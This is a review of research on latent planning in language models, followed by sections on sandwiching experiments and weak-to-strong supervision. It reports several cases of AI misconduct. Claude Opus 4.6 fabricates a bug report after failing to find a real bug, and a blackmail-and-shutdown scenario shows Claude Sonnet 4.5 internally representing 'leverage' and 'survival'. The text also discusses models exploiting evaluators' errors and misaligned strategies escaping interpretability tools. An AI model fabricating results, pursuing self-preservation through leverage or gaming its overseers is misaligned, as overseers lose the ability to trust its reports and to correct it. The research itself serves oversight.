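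Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why activations contain information about later text. A model may compute something now because it will be useful later, which they call pre-caching. Alternatively, whatever helps with the next token may happen to help later as well, which they call breadcrumbs. Ordinary training can produce both, because an error at one position also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. If $\ell_j$ is the expected error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, the training gradient is

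$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward work done in advance. Wu and colleagues removed them in what they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting model performed.

In an artificial task, a small transformer received a number $x$ and a flag at each position. It had to repeat $x$ unless the flag was on, in which case it had to add up $\sin(10x)$ for the previous ten numbers. With the flag on 1% of the time, the scaled error was 0.096 after ordinary training and 1.10 after myopic training. Always answering zero would have been only slightly worse, at 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine in advance, even though about 90% of them ($0.99^{10}$) would never be needed.

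On ordinary text, GPT-2 had a prediction error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that couldn't use earlier positions scored 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that GPT-2 relies mostly on breadcrumbs. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so some of the gap could reflect how well each size adapted to the change in training.

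Hanna and Ameisen's standard for latent planning applies to particular outputs. A model meets it if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things. The representation must cause the model to produce that word at least two tokens later, which is forward planning, and to write words beforehand that make the later one fit, which is backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only, since the model can write "is" without knowing which city comes next.

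The second condition makes this definition much stricter than decoding, but it doesn't include Wu and colleagues' criterion. A representation of "accountant" that leads a model to write "an" is useful immediately, so it could count as a breadcrumb even though the later word determines the earlier one. The model that computed sines stored them for later use without having chosen any output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses "planning-compatible" for representations that a probe detects and "causally active" for planning sites that activation patching confirms, and these terms are useful for reporting results.

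### From definition to experiment

A test of the stricter definition has five steps.

1. Choose a task in which an early word depends on a later one, and write prompts that leave little doubt about the later word.
2. Check the model's behaviour. Score each form of the early word separately, and check that the model can produce the later word at all.
3. Look for a representation of the later word that is active before the model writes the early one.
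4. Remove, strengthen or replace that representation, and measure the effect on both words.
5. Test rival explanations for the effect.

The story-writing task that Dong and colleagues used has a problem at the first step. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a continuation that mentions "a small, curious fox". Many animals are small and curious, so those words don't show that the model had already chosen a fox. The task also did poorly at the fourth step. Hanna and Ameisen trained similar probes, which worked well on some models. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the end of one prompt with those from the other. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. The model could have recovered its original choice from earlier in the prompt, which was still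 available to it. Even so, the information that the probes found at the final position seems to have had little effect on which animal appeared.

Interventions need an extra check when the later word is several tokens away, because changing the next token can change everything after it. Suppose a researcher alters the activation that stores the current number in the sequence 0, 2, 4 so that the model treats it as 14. The model might continue with 16, 18, 20 and 22, making the fourth new number 22 instead of 12. The edit could have changed that fourth number only by changing the numbers written before it. The researcher can test this by keeping the intervening text at 6, 8, 10 and seeing whether the fourth number still changes. For backward planning, the changes to the intervening words are themselves the evidence, so the researcher needs to measure whether the new words suit the new target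 better, not just whether they differ.

### The "an accountant" experiment

Hanna and Ameisen applied their definition to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as one about a biologist, because the models didn't follow the pattern without one.

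The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning, so Hanna and Ameisen reported recall separately for each article. Recall of "an", for example, is the share of the 105 "an" cases in which the model wrote "an". Recall of "a" was above 0.8 for every model. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an". Recall of "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 0.8 only at 14B.

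Small models might have failed because they hadn't learned the word "accountant". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, models larger than 4B parameters produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time, but the smallest models did so less often. The article also narrows the choice of noun, so this check can't fully separate a failure to plan from a failure to learn the noun.

A second task gives a clearer answer. The model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose "is" or "are" to agree with the number it is about to write. Small models often chose "are" and then correctly wrote "1". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to get the verb right. The 14B model, by contrast, tended to change the number to match the verb when it was given the wrong one.

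| Task | Early and later word in the example | Recall of the rarer early word | Effect of changing planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | an, accountant | Above 0.8 at 14B | Clear, but only for "an" |
| is / are | is, 1 | Perfect from 8B | Clear, but only for "is" |
| el / la (Spanish) | el, pulpo (octopus) | Never above 0.6 | Little |

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the plan in transcoder features that were active on the last word of the prompt, before the article. A feature counted as a planning feature if it promoted the intended noun or the start of it, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the attribution graphs, these features fed into others that promoted "a" or "an".

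Zeroing the planning features where a model had chosen correctly made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where it had failed made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because models write "a" by default and switch only when something specific favors "an". Amplifying the same number of random features never helped, so the gain doesn't come from strengthening features in general.

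The mid-sized models apparently have the planning mechanism but don't always activate it. When the 4B and 8B models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active in both cases, so a shortage of active planning features doesn't explain most of its remaining errors.

### Blocking indirect effects

An "accountant" feature could also produce "an" in a less interesting way. The direction it adds to the residual stream might happen to resemble the direction that scores the token "an", so the feature would raise the probability of "an" by itself, while some other part of the model detected that an article was due.

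To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features at their original values. Suppose amplification raises a planning feature from 2 to 10, and each unit adds 0.05 directly to the score for "an". The direct effect is then $8 \times 0.05 = 0.4$. If each unit also raises a "say 'an'" feature by 0.3, and each unit of that feature adds 0.5 to the score, the indirect effect is $8 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1.2$. Together the two effects add 1.6 to the score, but holding the "say 'an'" feature at its original value would reduce this to 0.4.

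In the actual experiment, the effects became much weaker. Zeroing did less damage, and amplification hurt as often as it helped. The planning features therefore depend on other features to produce the article, as backward planning would require.

These interventions measured only the probability of the article. In a separate test, Hanna and Ameisen amplified planning features while models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, which is evidence that the same kind of feature also produces the noun. They seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it, which is further evidence against a direct link between the features and the article. This also suggests that the models prepare for the noun only in some contexts, so success on this task doesn't imply a general ability to plan backwards.

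### Is "an accountant" a stored phrase?

A sceptic could argue that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of a long word, which few people would call planning. Blocking indirect effects doesn't settle the question, because a model could also retrieve a stored phrase through intermediate features.

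Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase much less likely to be stored as a single unit. The animals and starting numbers vary, and the model has to calculate how many remain. Changing the planning features affected the choice of "is" much as it affected the choice of "an".

This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Only the number 1 takes "is", so every example that provides evidence has the same later word, and "there is 1" is a common sequence. The verb also agrees with a quantity the model has already calculated, so the model could choose "is" because one dog remains, whether or not it is preparing to write "1". If the same representation leads to both words, the behavior still meets the definition, but it is a modest form of planning.

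Hanna and Ameisen found some further evidence in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun. They replaced the planning features in one sentence with those from another and checked whether the measure word changed to match. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%, and was about half as high when they blocked indirect effects. But they used only ten sentences, and a measure word and its noun can also form a familiar phrase.

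A better test of the objection would use invented nouns. A researcher could define "orvel" in the prompt as someone who repairs clocks, without putting an article before the word, and then ask for a sentence that needs one there. If features for "orvel" caused the model to write "an", a stored phrase could not be the reason.

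## What searches for planning have found in language models

A rhyming couplet is harder to explain as a stored phrase than "an accountant" is, because the model writes several words between reading the sound it has to match and producing the rhyme. Couplets have therefore become the common test of internal planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model could choose "rabbit" before it starts the next line, or it could improvise and look for a rhyme only near the end.

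Most studies intervene either at the last word of the first line, where the model gets the rhyme sound, or at the newline token that ends the line. A newline has no sound of its own, so if its activation contains information about the rhyme, attention must have moved it there from an earlier word.

### Couplets in Claude models

Lindsey and colleagues carried out the first such study of poetry in March 2025, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku completed the carrot couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" included features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The features therefore affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, as the strict definition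 of latent planning requires.

The team also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some of the results were awkward, such as a poem about a bot named Claude that continued "who tried to be helpful and green". Injection shows that Haiku can write towards a word, but not how often it chooses one in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed the rest or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

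Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the edited description to steer the model. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They count the steering as successful only about half the time. Even when "rabbit" disappeared, fewer than 80% of completions ended in "mouse" or "house", because some completions partly broke down.

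This is weak evidence about Opus because it comes from a single couplet. Without steering, Opus also wrote the same second line as Haiku, and that line had been online since March 2025, so Opus may have been recalling it. If so, the edit would still have changed the rhyme, but the "rabbit" on the newline might belong to a remembered line rather than one the model was composing.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives another example. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the Jacobian lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" in the activations changed "coming fight" to "morning light". Apart from the rhyme, only the word directly before it changed, so the swap doesn't show that the planned word had shaped the beginning of the line.

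### Couplets in open-weight models

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of poetry on 43 topics and had them write the second line. The 14B model rhymed exactly about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting matching vowels, as in "craze" and "page". After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Attribution graphs suggest that it began such lines with little planning. About halfway through the line, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought the "-ayed" sound forward and eventually produced "laid".

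To test for planning, researchers reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added strongly amplified rhyme features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning under the researchers' definition. They then removed the last word from the original and steered second lines and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case. Steering had changed words in the middle of the line, but those changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

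A minority of couplets showed planning over a short distance. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer models continuing children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, reporting planning in all 23 open models they tested. The models came from four families, and some had only one billion parameters. To switch a model from rhyming with "sick" to rhyming with "pain", they steered it at a single token, using the difference between its average activations on 85 first lines for each rhyme. Steering at the last word worked in every model. Except for a few of the models that were worst at rhyming, they produced the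 new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all.

They also measured whether the second line led towards its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. If a model had been working towards "trick", then given "And stood for years, enduring every", it should supply an "-ick" word more often than chance. This held for every model. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original.

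*Where's the Plan?* covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme clearly better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. In the Gemma-3 models, this advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, it was not clearly different from zero.

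The researchers then used activation patching on five pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". Replacing the newline activation in Gemma-3-27B redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The last word controlled the rhyme in earlier layers, and control passed to the newline around layer 30. In the other 13 models, patching the newline had little or no effect, while patching the last word worked in nearly all of them. Five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B appear to move the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Patching only the rhyme information that passed through those heads redirected the rhyme in 57% of samples, 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

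### Why the conclusions conflict

| Study | Model | Intervention | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing and injecting features | Newline | Changes the rhyme and the words before it |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Steering with an edited description | Newline | Works about half the time, on one couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Replacing rhyme features | End of first line | Changes the rhyme, but the line suits it no better |
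| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Steering with average differences | Last word or newline | Changes the rhyme and the line in all models |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 open models, up to 70B | Activation patching | Last word or newline | Newline controls the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *Where's the Plan?* used patching to measure which position controlled the final rhyme. Its prompts already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the test couldn't show whether a plan would have changed those words. The other 13 models may therefore still plan, even though they don't appear to keep the controlling information at the newline.

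The position matters because steering at the last word may change what the model has read without changing any plan. Suppose a researcher replaces "sick" with something like "pain" at that position. A model that improvises until the end of the second line, then looks back for the sound to match, will find "-ain" and rhyme with it. A model that had planned from the start would also rhyme with "-ain". The rhyme alone therefore can't show whether the model planned, so the claim that small models plan depends on the fill-in test.

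That test removes only the last word, so even a model that chose its rhyme two words before the end could pass. Maar and colleagues found some evidence of such late planning in Gemma 2 9B. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect at selected points in the second line. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually made a significant difference only towards its end.

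The other weakness is that "night", "light" and "bright" share a topic as well as a sound, so a second line that stays on the topic could lead to another "-ight" word without any planning. The chance level was the average rate of other rhyme families, which doesn't correct for this. The patching pairs are a better control because "fright" and "fear" mean nearly the same thing.

Differences between the tests could also explain the conflicting results on Qwen models. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished each line, and such strong steering may have hidden a small benefit from the wording. The fill-in test removes the first line and uses no steering, so the wording is the only clue and the test can detect weaker effects. Hanna and Ameisen's feature search also missed many rhyme features, which could have made their steering less effective.

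The two papers' Gemma results agree more closely than their headline findings suggest. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and *Where's the Plan?* tested no Gemma 2 models. In both models, this steering changed the wording of the next line as well as its rhyme. Two teams using different data have thus found that the newline position affects Gemma 3 27B's output, making this model the best-supported case among open models.

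The small sample limits how precise the estimate is in that case. The 63% comes from 100 completions of only five pairs of first lines, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Treating the completions as 100 independent trials would give an interval of about 53% to 72%. The published interval is wider because it correctly uses the pairs as the units, but five pairs are too few to show how the effect varies across rhymes in general.

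Many of the open models probably keep the required rhyme sound available and begin to shape the line only near its end. The evidence that a model chooses a specific word before the line begins is stronger for Claude Haiku, but outsiders can't repeat that experiment. In Gemma, the newline might store only a sound to match, and the model might choose the word later.

### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

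Games make it easier to check a claimed plan because the rules determine what can follow each move. *Where's the Plan?* cites Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. In a chess puzzle with one winning sequence, a researcher knows which later move makes the first one good. If the network represents that later move, disrupting the representation should make the network less likely to play the first move. A disruption of the same size elsewhere on the board should have less effect.

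Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, allows a similar check. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A researcher could read a box's planned route from a network, then add a wall across it. If the network is planning ahead, the represented route should change, and a simple program can check whether the new one works. No such program exists for poems, because many final words are acceptable and a line that ends in "habit" can be as good as one that ends in "rabbit".

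Researchers can't tell from a game's rules whether a network uses what it represents, so game studies need interventions too. They also need to distinguish a plan from a representation of the current position. Transformers trained on the board game Othello represent the state of the board, and researchers have altered the models' behaviour by changing those representations. But a network can represent where the pieces are without looking ahead. Even firm evidence of look-ahead in chess would show only that a network trained on a single game can learn it. A language model has a less obvious reason to learn it, since a good next word often doesn't depend on a distant one.

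### Evidence of longer plans

There is much less evidence that models plan beyond a line. On ordinary text, the probes in *Where's the Plan?* predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. This is a demanding test, because a model could have settled on a topic or an argument without choosing any particular later word.

Models' written reasoning provides some evidence of planning over longer distances. Maar and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that justified it. An answer can thus influence many sentences before it appears. However, the nudge had already suggested the answer, so the models didn't have to choose one to work towards themselves.

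The Jacobian lens has also picked up strategies. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model was shown a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to decide whether to repeat the choice. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping the representations of these words reversed the decision in both directions. The strategy therefore affected the action, but the action was a single letter and the prompt had named both options.

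In a longer scenario, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fictional company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement, and "leverage", "threatening" and "solution" just before the response. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs over six versions of the scenario. The lens readings may show that it had recognised or considered blackmail as an option, but they are poor evidence that it intended to act.

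In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's core code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the turning point and "fake" on the word "add", before the model's text mentioned any deception. "Fake" stayed prominent while the model wavered between faking the bug and making another honest attempt to find one. This pattern is closer to a course of action that lasts over many words. But it comes from a single transcript that the researchers selected, and they report no intervention showing that the "fake" representation caused the fabrication.

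The source of a reading also matters. In a case much like the rigged calculator, Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong result, but the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong value arrived. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Someone who saw only the lens reading could easily have taken it for a plan to deceive.

### Planning a word and pursuing a goal

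A couplet gives the model one target, which no longer matters once the line ends. Pursuing a goal means choosing different actions in different circumstances because they serve the same end. To test for this, a researcher could block the action a model seems to be preparing and see whether it reaches the same result another way. They could also make the action pointless while leaving it available. If the model still takes it, the action was probably a habit or a response to the prompt.

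Representations of the suspected goal should also affect the model's behavior across these situations. Steering towards "leverage" might produce threats only because it makes the model more likely to use related words. The evidence would be stronger if the same representation led to threats in one setting and to quietly copying files in another, and if removing it reduced both.

Success with rhymes is weak evidence of this ability. Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contributed little when the model answered questions whose final noun determined "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models learn to plan one kind of task at a time. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, which is mildly reassuring about secret goals in those models but is not direct evidence about larger ones. They also suggest that training could change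 how much models plan. In ordinary pretraining, a model that has written the wrong article still gets the correct one from the training text before it predicts the noun. Some forms of reinforcement learning make a model continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

### Interpreting a null result

If an intervention has no effect, it may have missed the layer or position that matters. On Opus 4.6, for example, adding the edited direction at the newline often changed the rhyme, but replacing the entire activation with one rebuilt from the edited description did not. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, that replacement worked consistently when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. If they had tried only replacement on Opus, they might have concluded that its newline held no plan.

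As in other ablations, a second copy of the information elsewhere in the model can also hide an effect. Maar and colleagues suggest that even in the two Gemma models, some rhyme information bypasses the newline because later words can attend directly to the end of the first line.

The null result for Llama-3.1-70B is more informative than most because the same method worked at another position in the model's input. Patching every layer at the newline redirected the rhyme in 2% of samples, while patching every layer at the last word redirected it in 75%. The newline alone therefore does not control the model's rhymes, but the model could still store a plan at the last word or form one partway through the second line.

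A small study can easily miss rare planning. If a model planned in one couplet out of twenty, a study of five independent couplets would have a 77% chance of including no case of it ($0.95^5$). With 100 couplets, the chance would fall below 1%. A broad conclusion that the model doesn't plan would also require tests at several positions and layers, on tasks that the model can't do well by improvising.

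Finding nothing is even weaker evidence when the search is for goals. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not pass through the representations the Jacobian lens reads. If a lens shows no strategic words before a harmful action, the model may have had no strategy, or it may have learned the behaviour so thoroughly that it no longer represents the strategy in words.

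## Designing a sandwiching experiment

Tools that read a model's internals can miss a harmful strategy, so developers also rely on people to judge the model's output. This only works if those people can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or compliance with the user's request.

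Supervision of this kind is hard to study because someone must be able to check the model's answers to tell whether a method has worked, but supervisors who can check the answers themselves don't need the method. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed getting around this by choosing a task where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another.

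Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, an early large model. GPT-3 had learned from a lot of medical text, but it tended to answer like a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. In a sandwiching experiment on this task, laypeople would be the evaluators and doctors would be the experts.

The experts have to stay out of the process until they score the result, because a method that depends on their help would be no use with a model that surpasses every expert. In the comments on the proposal, Cotra endorsed a strict version of this rule, under which no data from the experts may be used in training either. The evaluators' satisfaction can't be the final score, because a model can learn to give answers that look good to them without being good.

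Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the evaluators keep trying to get good performance from the model until they are convinced they have it. The experts then check the result, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, without correction from experts. Each pass through the outer loop gives the researchers some expert information, so they should hold back a task or a set of questions for a final test.

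### Task, evaluator, help and outcome

In a suitable task, experts can score answers reliably and do much better than unaided evaluators, and the model knows something the evaluators don't. Multiple-choice questions are convenient because an existing answer key can replace the experts, but few real requests are multiple choice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) had models write requirements documents for websites and scored each document by the share of a list of requirements it met. It scored documents rather than finished code because coding errors could obscure whether the model had understood the user. One commenter on Cotra's proposal objected that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice, so success there would be weak evidence about ethical questions that have no agreed standard.

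Researchers can make the evaluator weaker than the model by recruiting people with no training in the field, giving capable people too little time, or withholding a text that the model can read. The choice affects which checks the evaluator can still make. An evaluator without time to read a story can ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the text, but one without legal training may not be able to tell whether a court case supports the model's conclusion.

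The evaluator can also be a smaller AI model. This is cheap and fast, so researchers can try many methods, but an AI's mistakes may differ from a person's. In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues had one AI model play the user and another play the expert. The simulated user had the target document, which may have made its answers more consistent than a real person's. However, the researchers checked the simulated user against real interactions.

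The simplest kind of help is conversation, in which the evaluator questions the model freely. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer. In debate, the evaluator is the judge. Decomposition splits the task into pieces that the evaluator can handle. For example, Zhou and colleagues broke each website into a tree of small decisions. The user chose or ranked options, or replied that they didn't know or didn't care.

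Researchers must also decide which answer the model will defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *Confirmation bias* that some studies assign the model a side at random, so it argues for the correct answer half the time and an evaluator who always agrees with it scores only 50%. In practice, evaluators usually expect a capable model to be right, which can bias them. To include that bias, Recchia and colleagues showed participants the model's own answers and told them it was correct most of the time, but not always.

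Finally, researchers can measure either the evaluator's judgements or the behaviour of a model trained on them. Cotra had training in mind, but judgements are easier to measure. Good judgements don't guarantee a good model, because the model can learn to exploit the evaluator's remaining errors. For example, an evaluator might be right 90% of the time but accept any false claim that has a citation. A model trained on its judgements could then learn to add citations to false claims.

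### The four arms and gap recovered

A sandwiching experiment needs four arms. The scores below are hypothetical.

| Arm | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | What the evaluator can do without help | 55% |
| Model alone | What the evaluator would score by accepting every answer | 65% |
| Evaluator with help | The method under test | 76% |
| Expert ceiling | The best supervision available | 90% |

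Gap recovered is the share of the distance between the unaided evaluator and the expert ceiling that the method closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{evaluator with help} - \text{evaluator alone}}{\text{expert ceiling} - \text{evaluator alone}} = \frac{76 - 55}{90 - 55} = 0.60$$

But the evaluator with help is only 11 points better than the model alone. An evaluator who accepted every model answer would already recover $10/35$, or 0.29, of the gap. A method can even do worse than the model alone. In one of Recchia and colleagues' studies, participants were right 71% of the time after talking to the model, compared with 75% for the model alone. The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. If the unaided evaluator scored 85% and the experts 90%, a gain of two points would count as 0.40 recovered.

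Doing better than both the evaluator alone and the model alone still doesn't show that the evaluator can judge the model's answers. Suppose the questions have four options, and the evaluator knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives the 55% in the table. With the model available, the evaluator could keep the answers they know and accept the model's answer to everything else. If the model is right on 65% of those questions, the total is

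$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.65 = 0.79$$

This is higher than the 76% in the table, even though the evaluator hasn't assessed any of the model's answers. To detect this strategy, researchers can record each evaluator's answer and confidence before the help begins. They can also choose questions about which the evaluators know very little. Recchia and colleagues did both, using questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

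### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first experiment based on Cotra's proposal. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each of two tasks. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF. Participants could ask it anything and could reset the conversation, for example to see whether it would give the same answer again.

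One task used MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, which contains multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question. The model received the whole text. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

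| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

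For individuals, the gap recovered is 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. People with the model did about 18 points better than the model asked directly, but only about 10 points better than the model with the best prompting method. In that method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences chose one attempt. Weak prompting in the model-alone arm can therefore make people's contribution look much more valuable than it is.

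The expert scores are less certain than the others because no experts took part. The MMLU figure is a guess at how well a committee of experts would do, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who read without a time limit. The number of questions also limits precision. If the questions are independent, the difference between two combined-vote scores has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The 36-point gain on QuALITY is far larger, but the 12-point gain on MMLU is borderline.

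On MMLU, participants said it helped to ask the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or to present each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat between questions. On QuALITY, they said it helped to ask for quotations and check them against the story. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

These strategies may not explain the MMLU result. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right when a conversation went beyond one turn. They suggest that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A rough calculation supports this. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the rest knows about 43% of them. Keeping those and accepting the model's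 direct answers to the others would give

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 = 0.756$$

or almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people don't know, which is probably too generous, so some participants may have evaluated its answers after all. Long conversations may also have been a sign of hard questions rather than a cause of errors. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the 76.8% that participants reached, so checking the model against the text probably helped there.

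Bowman and colleagues give six reasons not to rely on their method for more capable models:

- They used only multiple-choice questions and did not train the model on what participants learned from it.
- Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which strategies worked. Real supervisors would have to judge that for themselves. The effect seems to have been small, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.
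- Conversation draws out only what the model will say when someone asks.
- The researchers excluded one person from each group for doing better alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) than the model's best result. This kept the model more capable than the evaluators, but it also removed the people it was least likely to help. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%.
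- Participants were sometimes confident and wrong. When the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.
- Multiple-choice questions are common online, so the model had already had some training on the task.

Errors made with high confidence are the most serious problem for supervision. On MMLU, the model's help raised participants' average confidence by 26 percentage points, from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy by only 18.

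### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied a related problem without human evaluators. They used a small model to train a large one and measured how far the large model surpassed its teacher. The design has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels, including its mistakes.
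3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

The student can surpass the small model that supervises it because pretraining may already have taught it most of what the task requires, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. With unlimited training on these weak labels, however, the student should also learn to copy the labels' mistakes and do no better than the small model.

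The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{large model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

PGR resembles gap recovered, but its ceiling is the large model's best performance, not an expert's, and it always measures the behaviour of a trained model. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, the large model trained on correct labels 80%, and human experts 95%. The PGR is $10/20$, or 0.50, but the student closed only $10/35$, or 0.29, of the gap to the experts. A PGR of 1 would mean only that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

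Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. In chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where the PGR was usually about 10%. This is discouraging for RLHF, the standard method of training assistants, because it depends on such predictions.

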